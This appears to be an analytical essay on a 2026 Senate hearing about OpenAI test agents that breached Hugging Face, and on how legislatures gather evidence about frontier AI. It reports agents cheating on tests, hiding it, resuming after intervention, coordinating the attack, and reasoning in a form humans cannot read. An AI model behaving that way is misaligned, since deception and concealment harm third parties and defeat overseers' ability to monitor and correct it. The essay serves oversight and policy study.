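The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists the affiliations of the five witnesses. Chris Painter is president of METR. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models. Paul Ohm is a law professor at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette is an executive at Dragos, a firm that protects industrial control systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on forecasting at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Nobody from Hugging Face or the government testified.

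| Witness | Evidence about what had happened | Forecast | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | Scale of the agents' cooperation and concealment | None reported | Public disclosure of capabilities and incidents |
| Hobbhahn | Models deceiving people, and reasoning that people cannot fully read | Fully automated AI researchers possible within two years | Evaluators inside companies |
| Kokotajlo | Limits on METR's access | 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Disclosure, and less computing power for AI research |
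| Ohm | Gaps in existing law | Years of confusing court cases | Strict liability for the worst harms |
| Gaudette | A failed attack on a water utility | None reported | Better sharing of information about threats |

Painter (2026) said in his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually observed. Liu (2026) reports Painter's figures in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

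About 7% of the agents took part, but this is not the chance that any one agent will misbehave, because the agents were reading each other's messages and a single bad idea could spread to hundreds of them. The meaning of the figure also depends on why the other 8,800 stayed off the board. If they found it and ignored it, most agents behaved well, but if they never came across it, the better figure is the 58% of agents on the board who joined the attack. Neither Liu nor Roll Call reports a senator asking which was the case.

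Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the harder problem that the public may never hear of many such incidents. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who explained that a company comes under strong pressure to disclose an incident that harms somebody else but can keep quiet about one that stays inside its own systems. An OpenAI employee had told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Kokotajlo told senators that there had been several rogue swarms and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

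### Reasoning that people can't read

Hobbhahn testified that researchers were already seeing "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing other goals. Investigators can sometimes catch this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer interpret. Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months", implying that they had reached that point a year earlier.

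Gallego's follow-up was the best test of a technical claim in the published accounts. Hobbhahn explained that a year earlier researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that people could not fully understand. When Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such a system, Hobbhahn said that there was no reliable solution yet and that training other models to translate would be "very brittle".

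The details are less dramatic than "minus 12 months" implies. Hobbhahn described one model whose reasoning had become partly unreadable, while Gallego had asked about communication in general. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that readability was only partly lost in July 2026, because three people working for six days could follow much of what hundreds of agents had written to each other. It also shows how much investigators would lose if agents stopped writing in English. This evidence supports Hobbhahn's request that developers preserve readable reasoning.

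Hobbhahn's request for evaluators inside companies also has decent support, because the agents did their damage before any public release, so testing the finished product would have been too late. But Apollo carries out evaluations of this kind and could benefit from the request. A senator could have asked him what an evaluator inside OpenAI would have noticed in June that the company's own staff had missed.

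### Automated research by 2028

In the text of his opening statement (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), Kokotajlo (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI intended to automate the whole process of AI research. His most important claim was his guess that there was about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. He said people would then be like a company's board of directors, relying on explanations written by AI. He feared that agents might repeat the July breach on a far larger scale and that nobody would notice in time.

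The witness gave a date and a probability and called it a guess, but most witnesses in earlier hearings had offered less. He did not say what would count as automation. By his account, AI already writes almost all the code at these companies, and that could be called automated research today.

*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), a post about his own testimony, cites Anthropic's statement that its Claude models led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If the 26% was current when he testified, a straight line through the two figures reaches 100% in the middle of 2028, close to both men's forecasts. But two points can't establish a trend, and the last parts of the work may be the hardest. It is also unclear what "led" means when a person chose the project. Senators could naturally have raised these questions,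 but neither Liu nor Roll Call records any senator asking for the basis of either forecast.

Parts of Kokotajlo's description of the breach went beyond the evidence. He said that "the AIs" knew they were acting outside their assigned tasks, whereas the Center for AI Safety wrote that some of them realized it. He also said that the agents had apparently undergone alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. If so, the standard tests missed the problem, which is among the most useful facts about the incident.

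Kokotajlo's main proposal was to limit computing power. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of theirs for AI research, and suggested cutting that share to something like 10%. Researchers would then have a fifth of the computing power they have now, but they would be back to the current amount if the companies' total grew fivefold. A limit on the amount of computing power used for research would therefore be more reliable than a limit on the share.

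### "You break it, you pay for it"

Hawley was most interested in liability. The day before the hearing, he announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to clarify that criminal hacking laws apply to both. At the hearing, he argued more broadly that companies should pay for damage their agents cause. Krishnan (2026) described this as strict liability in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

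Under a recklessness standard, a company is liable if it knew about a serious risk and went ahead anyway, so Hugging Face would have to prove what OpenAI knew in May and early July. Under strict liability, the developer is liable regardless of what it knew, even if it took every reasonable precaution. A recklessness standard may also give a company a reason not to look too closely at its agents.

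Ohm told senators that existing law offers some remedies, including state claims for negligence and defective products and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law fits less well, because many hacking offenses require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with people in mind. He recommended strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach might not qualify under his rule, since the only reported damage was to a technology company's systems.

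The question had already reached the courts on September 29, when a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group asked for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

Gaudette's evidence concerned a different danger, a person misusing AI rather than an agent escaping human control. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had steered an attacker toward the part of a water utility's network that controls its equipment, and had then tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Gaudette said that AI was not inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". The case has little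 bearing on liability for rogue agents, but it is good evidence for changing default credentials, a cheap measure suited to the many small American utilities that lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

### Would China restrain its agents?

Several senators worried that American safeguards would help China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gallego was skeptical and asked whether a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue agents run loose in an economy it tightly controls.

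Gallego's argument is persuasive about what Beijing wants. The Communist Party has an obvious reason to fear software that ignores instructions and organizes in secret. But OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face either, and a government determined to control AI agents may still fail. Gallego also doesn't answer Ernst, who was talking about the pace of development. China could police agents strictly on its public networks while its laboratories built more capable ones as fast as they could.

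Both senators may therefore be right. If so, the drawback of a safeguard depends on how much it slows American developers. Reporting an incident takes someone a few days, but cutting research computing by four-fifths would slow a company a great deal, so Ernst's objection is serious in that case. None of the five witnesses was a specialist on China, so nobody in the room could say what Chinese law requires of developers. Gallego then asked Hobbhahn about unreadable reasoning.

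### Earlier hearings and a private briefing

Two House hearings in 2025 had covered related topics. At one on competition with China, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* to warn of a rogue AI army. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, praised a Republican's question about the strategic surprise that automated AI research might bring, but still found too much obsession with beating China. On December 17, 2025, House Homeland Security subcommittees examined how a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 targets. According to Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, the four witnesses included Logan Graham of Anthropic, so the company that made the model answered questions in public. Anthropic's situation was easier to explain than OpenAI's in 2026, since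 outsiders had misused its product. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders instead arranged an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach for METR, with nobody from the AI companies. Because the briefing was private, outsiders cannot check which of the speakers' claims senators questioned.

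### From the testimony to the bills

Members of Congress had started drafting laws well before Hawley's hearing. On July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) described an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt models, and a bipartisan House bill that would require independent security audits. In early September, Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported a plan for federal standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks.

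Senate negotiators were also working on a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. OpenAI favored the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the day before the hearing.

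Three stronger proposals had been made by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them from the viewpoint of people who want strict rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies and set safety standards that models must meet. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators, as the MONITOR Act would, but would set no binding federal standards. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

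| Provision | Witness who asked for something similar | Other source |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI) | Hobbhahn | |
| Independent evaluation organizations (MONITOR, FRONTIER) | Hobbhahn | The House audit bill of July |
| Liability for models' unintended acts against others (SAFE AI) | Ohm | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework |
| Limits on growth in capabilities or computing (SAFE AI) | Kokotajlo | Company leaders' calls to "pace the frontier" |
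| Power to block a model (all three) | None reported | The Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft |
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | None reported | The Trump administration's practice, and the licensing proposals of 2023 |
| No override of stronger state laws (all three) | None reported | Advocacy groups' letter of September 16 |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest match to the testimony. It requires tests before a company uses a model internally, which directly addresses the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Its liability rule would also cover the breach, but Ohm's might not. It would let federal officials limit how fast companies increase capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight", which in effect could stop the fully automated research that Kokotajlo described. The resemblance does not prove that the hearing caused any of this. For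 example, a House bill had included independent audits two months earlier, and ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had demanded compulsory audits in a letter to Senate leaders two weeks before the hearing.

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't reflect some of the testimony. They mention neither help for water utilities nor a duty to keep models' reasoning readable, although Gallego had drawn out better evidence for that duty than for most of the provisions in the table. MONITOR's approvals would depend on tests, as in the licensing proposals of 2023, although Kokotajlo had told senators that models' behavior in evaluations would soon reveal almost nothing about how they would act elsewhere. Nobody appears to have asked him what this meant for a law that relied on evaluations.

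The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is how slowly it would take effect. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028, three months before the date by which Kokotajlo thinks research is as likely as not to be automated.

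### The objections

Nobody on the panel argued that the risk was small, and the senators who resisted new rules, such as Ernst and the Florida Republican Rick Scott, talked mainly about China. A skeptical witness could have pointed out that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and set them hacking tasks, so the hacking that followed was not very surprising. The models' known aim was to get the answers to a test, and Painter's figures don't show that they wanted power for its own sake. The one attack that Gaudette described in detail failed because the password had been changed.

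These are good reasons not to treat the breach as a preview of human extinction. They are weaker reasons to do nothing, because the agents also hid their actions and resumed them after OpenAI intervened, and neither behavior was part of any task. The unreported incidents that worried Kim could also make the risk look smaller than it is.

Another objection is that strict rules would protect the largest companies from competition. Suppose approval for a model costs $10 million. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. This objection applies most to MONITOR, which would bar anyone from releasing an advanced model without approval, and much less to a duty to report incidents. A bill could reduce the problem by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Limits on growth could also entrench the leaders,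 since a company that is behind can't catch up if everyone has to grow at the same capped rate.

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He suggested checking whether progress toward automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI slowed measurably, as he said it would if the rules were real. This test would distinguish real limits from empty promises, but it wouldn't show whether the rules had hurt smaller rivals more.

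Kim worried that voluntary promises might be "empty declarations". The day before the hearing, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump has urged Congress to hold back on regulation, and most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee stayed close to his position. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). They can reintroduce the proposals, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

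## What legislatures have to work with: staff, powers, access and time

The US Congress once had its own agency for judging new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and the law that created it is still in force. The OTA grew out of a complaint Senator Edward Bartlett made in 1963, that committees too often relied for expert advice on "the very scientists who have conceived the program". He was talking about government research, but his complaint also fits frontier AI, because sixty years later senators were learning about AI risk largely from people who had built the systems.

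### Technical staff in Washington

Congress founded the OTA in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. It had up to 143 permanent staff, many contractors, and a budget that reached $21.3 million in 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 prices). Its reports set out options without recommending one. Critics said that the reports came too slowly for legislation, that some were biased, and that the office duplicated other agencies' work. In 1995 a Congress intent on shrinking government stopped funding it.

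The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has since taken over part of the OTA's work. It set up a science and technology team in 2019 with 49 staff. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 staff for 2025, more than the OTA's permanent staff, and counted 41 PhDs on the team. The team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024 and had published 32 technology assessments by then.

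Few of GAO's assessments bear on frontier AI risk. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments that GAO had finished or started since 2019. Eight have "artificial intelligence" in the title, including three on generative AI and one on cybersecurity, but no title mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. GAO has also published a framework for comparing countries' competitiveness in AI. Brown, GAO's acting head, wrote that at least 95% of its resources go to work that Congress requests or requires, so the gap reflects members' requests more than the limits of the team's abilities.

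The team's future depends on annual budgets. Brown asked for enough money to employ 3,210 people across GAO, about 10% fewer than in late 2024. House appropriators instead approved a 25% cut, to $612 million, in a party-line vote of 34 to 28, Roll Call reported. Democrats on the committee said more than 1,000 employees would lose their jobs. If those losses were spread proportionately across GAO, the technology team would lose about 50 of its 175 posts. GAO's head in 2025 warned in a letter, reported by MeriTalk, that a deeper cut proposed that year would reverse the effort to build scientific expertise inside Congress. Congress did not adopt the deeper cut.

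The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions on every subject and had 543 employees in fiscal 2019, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It published an overview of AI for members in August 2023. Such a briefing helps a senator understand what a language model is, but the service does not run its own tests.

### Support in other legislatures

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings for both Houses. It published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on the policy implications the following month, both after the Lords committee had finished questioning witnesses. Select committees can also appoint specialist advisers, as the Lords did with Wooldridge. One adviser can explain a technical argument quickly and cheaply, but an inquiry that covers biology, cybersecurity and copyright needs more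 kinds of knowledge than one person has.

The European Parliament has a research service and a panel of members that commissions studies of new technology. The research service published a short briefing on general-purpose AI in March 2023, in time for the committees that wrote Article 28b to use it. The Senate of Canada listed three Library of Parliament analysts on its social affairs committee's AI study, which covers literacy, jobs, data, discrimination and regulation as well as safety.

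The number of staff matters less if they work on the right document. The staff who analyzed SB 1047 in California had no technology assessment office to support them, but they found a serious flaw in the bill's fine-tuning threshold. They had a specific number to check and a vote to prepare for, unlike a researcher who writes a general briefing months before a hearing.

### What it takes to compel a witness

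A committee of Congress can subpoena a witness or documents, usually by a decision of its chair or a majority vote. If the witness refuses, the full chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the case to federal prosecutors, who may decline to bring it. In some cases Congress can also ask a court to order compliance. This can take months, so committees usually negotiate. Altman faced no legal penalty for refusing to appear in September 2026 because he had been invited, not subpoenaed.

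The minority party can do little more than ask the chair for a hearing. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to its chair urging him to call the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to a hearing on AI, where she could question them only if he agreed to hold it.

Select committees in the Commons may "send for persons, papers and records", but no court will enforce their orders. A committee must report a refusal to the whole House, which last imposed a fine in 1666. In 2019 the House admonished the political strategist Dominic Cummings for refusing to give evidence to a committee, but took no further action. Ministers normally attend by convention, because a committee cannot order a member of either House to appear.

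These powers are even weaker against a foreign company. In 2018 a Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents only because an American software executive who had copies was visiting London. The following year ETHI, the Canadian committee that later studied superintelligence, summoned Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook. Neither came, and the most the committee could do was approve a summons to be served if either entered Canada. The European Parliament can withdraw lobbyists' passes, as it did with Amazon's in 2024, but it cannot force a company to send its chief executive.

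Most leading developers are American, so Congress has much more power over them than the other legislatures do. A British committee could order a manager in OpenAI's London office to attend, but that manager might know nothing about an evaluation in San Francisco and have no access to the logs.

### What legislators can see of government testing

In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements giving the US government access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would test the models. On June 2 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models up to 30 days before release.

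Much of this testing takes place out of public view. The Next Web reported that the government had classified its benchmarks for hacking ability and the threshold for which models the framework covers. The framework itself was not classified, but the government would not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, so policymakers outside the process would have to guess at the rules.

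There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published benchmark for hacking could help attackers, and developers could train models to pass it. But those reasons don't apply to a list of the agencies involved or to a company's right to appeal, both of which members of Congress wanted to know about.

Members of both parties tried to find out more. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, released a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In August, five Democrats sent the administration nine questions, including what standards it used and whether outside experts could take part in benchmarking. In their letter, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They objected in particular to a June order in which the Commerce Department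 had used export controls, a power delegated by Congress, to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models. The department had not disclosed the security concern behind the order. According to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026), two Democratic senators were still asking about the industry's influence on the framework by October 6.

The clearest refusal came in November, to a nonprofit rather than to Congress. Protect Democracy had sued four agencies in September, complaining that they had shared "almost no details" about who took part or how the reviews worked, as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release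 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which states that it gives no authority to withhold information from Congress. A committee would therefore start from a stronger position than the group did, but it would still need a majority willing to subpoena an administration of its own party.

The same month, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the White House had asked officials at the testing center (by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) to report informally to a White House office. The story does not show that anyone altered a result, but a committee that obtains test results would now have to ask who saw them first and whether anyone asked for changes.

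British committees depend on the AISI for test results, and AI companies give the AISI access to their models voluntarily. Ordinary select committees do not routinely see classified material. Reviewing it is the job of the Intelligence and Security Committee, a separate group of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies.

Hiring an independent tester would only partly solve this, because the best models run on computers that their developers control. A developer or its government could cut off the tester's access halfway through an inquiry. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), researchers told MPs in July 2026 that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%.

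### Company records and embedded evaluators

Congress also questions companies directly. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that leading AI companies had given classified briefings, and that senators had written to developers about security. The senators asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals it employed and how many had privileged access to model weights. Numerical answers would be easy to compare from year to year, but without a subpoena, the company decides whether to provide them.

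Some outside evaluators now have far more access to AI companies than any legislator does. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluator to delay publication.

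An evaluation under these terms is better than a company's own account. A committee can ask the evaluator what the public report means and whether the redactions changed its conclusions, questions that METR and Redwood answered unprompted after the Hugging Face breach. Limits on scope are harder to deal with, because evaluators can report only on what they examined. If an agreement excludes the incident a committee is investigating, members need the company's logs or a witness from inside the company.

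### How long an inquiry takes

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report 210 days after launching its study, and peers debated the report 293 days later. The other two studies in the table took much longer. The count of model generations includes only whole-number releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it includes GPT-4 but not GPT-4 Turbo.

| Study | Launch | Report | Days | New generations meanwhile |
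|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords, language models | July 7, 2023 | February 2, 2024 | 210 | 2: Claude 2, Gemini 1 |
| Commons, AI governance | October 20, 2022 | May 28, 2024 | 586 | 6: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Gemini 1, Claude 1, 2 and 3 |
| Canadian Senate, AI's impact | October 2, 2025 | Due by December 31, 2026 | Up to 455 | 4 so far: Gemini 3 and 4, Claude 5, GPT-6 |

Version numbers are a crude measure, since companies choose them partly for marketing. Bengio and colleagues gave another estimate when they reported that the length of agents' tasks was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the tasks would have become twice as long during the Lords inquiry and nearly seven times as long during the Commons one, and would become more than four times as long during the Canadian study.

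An interim report can help a committee that is short of time. The Commons committee published one after 315 days, and the Senate of Canada released one in 2026 after only six meetings. Senators stopped taking evidence for it on May 8. The government announced a new AI strategy on June 4 and introduced a bill with rules for chatbots on June 10. The senators mentioned both in their report but said it was hard to comment further on a bill that might change. They recommended a regulator and compulsory testing before release, and suggested studying emergency planning for superintelligence in a later phase. A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

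Elections can delay committees even more than gathering evidence does. The Commons committee published its final report two days before Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, so MPs had no chance to debate it before the election, which also delayed the government's reply. By contrast, Hawley, who did not need other members to agree on a text, held his hearing on rogue agents about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

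Evidence about capabilities goes out of date fastest, so committees could ask two or three witnesses just before publication whether anything had changed.

### What research shows about committees

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell studied seven Commons select committees in *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013) and found that the government accepted about 40% of their recommendations and implemented a similar share. This is higher than the committees' reputation suggests, though ministers may have been planning some of the measures anyway.

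Who gets to testify also matters, because a committee rarely hears an argument that none of its witnesses holds. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) cites work showing that partisan incentives affect whom Congress turns to for information, and other work raising concerns that too few witnesses are women. The Canadian ethics committee heard from too few women, and its nearly uniform panels show that a witness list can be narrow without being partisan.

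Rudra and colleagues collected transcripts of 16,130 congressional hearings from 2003 to 2022, with 69,149 witnesses, and used software to separate questions from answers. They removed speakers' names and trained a language model to predict each questioner's party from the wording alone. The model was right 59% of the time, compared with about 52% for always guessing the party that spoke more often.

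The committees that have handled frontier AI vary considerably.

| Hearings | Model's accuracy | Always guessing the commoner party | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All committees | 59.0% | 51.7% | 7.4 |
| Judiciary, both chambers | 62.5% | 55.2% | 7.4 |
| Senate Homeland Security | 67.1% | 64.0% | 3.1 |
| Senate Commerce | 61.0% | 60.5% | 0.4 |

The difference between the parties can be small even in a combative committee. Rudra and colleagues suggest that in some of these committees, both parties question witnesses in the same aggressive style. The difference also doesn't measure the quality of the questions. A Democrat and a Republican might both ask for a probability, or both waste their five minutes repeating their own party's vocabulary.

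The transcripts stop in April 2022, before the first frontier AI hearings covered here, and official versions take two months to two years to appear. But the data could support a more useful study that doesn't require knowing the questioner's party. Researchers could mark every request for a number, a method or a second source, then see which committees make such requests and whether witnesses answer them.

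### Reviving the technology office, and other reforms

Congress could revive the OTA without a new founding law by funding it and appointing its board and advisory council. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, less than a fifth of the office's last full budget when adjusted for inflation, but the final spending law left it out. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* argued that GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which were supposed to fill the gap, had fewer staff than when the OTA existed. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* renewed the call to revive the OTA after those cuts were proposed.

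The old law requires executive agencies to give the office information when it asks. The office's board has six voting members from each party and can issue subpoenas by majority vote, so neither party could issue one alone, but seven members could do so even if the leadership were reluctant. Such a board could have demanded the administration's testing framework. The law bars the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it would have to hire outside evaluators to test a model. Several of the best-qualified groups now work inside OpenAI or Anthropic and would have to explain how they would handle the conflict of interest.

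Other proposals build on existing institutions. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, considers a new congressional technology office, a center inside GAO, and an office for a congressional science adviser. The National Academy of Public Administration had suggested the adviser in a study that Congress ordered in 2018, along with more resources for GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, defended the agency's existing capacity, citing his team's technical advice and prototypes. The team has grown a great deal since it began, which strengthens his case. A separate office would be no safer from cuts, because it would depend on the same appropriators, who have closed such an office before.

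These bodies would not necessarily be fast. A standing panel of researchers could help a committee within days, by suggesting questions before a hearing and checking the answers afterwards. Panel members would have to declare any funding from AI companies, and the committee would need to include researchers who disagree with each other. Joint committees, which legislators in Canada and Australia have discussed in different forms, could reduce duplication but would not by themselves make it easier to get documents from a company.

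A legislature could give a small cross-party group, with security-cleared staff, the right to read evaluators' unredacted reports and government test results under secure conditions. The group could then tell the public whether the published versions had left out anything important, without revealing how to carry out an attack. But members who learn something alarming may be unable to explain it to the colleagues whose votes they need.

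### Is expertise the real shortage?

Much of the evidence supports the view that legislators need independence and legal skill more than technical knowledge. Hawley did not need to understand machine learning to read Altman's sworn statement aloud to a former board member and ask if it was true. More PhDs at GAO would not make a company answer an invitation or make the White House release its framework. A lawyer who knows when to demand a document and a chair willing to annoy the party leadership might achieve more.

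But committees also need staff with the time to read the documents and the knowledge to recognize which ones matter. By Painter's account, the agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At a minute each, one person working a 40-hour week would need about 29 weeks to read them all, and three analysts, the number on the Canadian Senate's study, would need almost ten.
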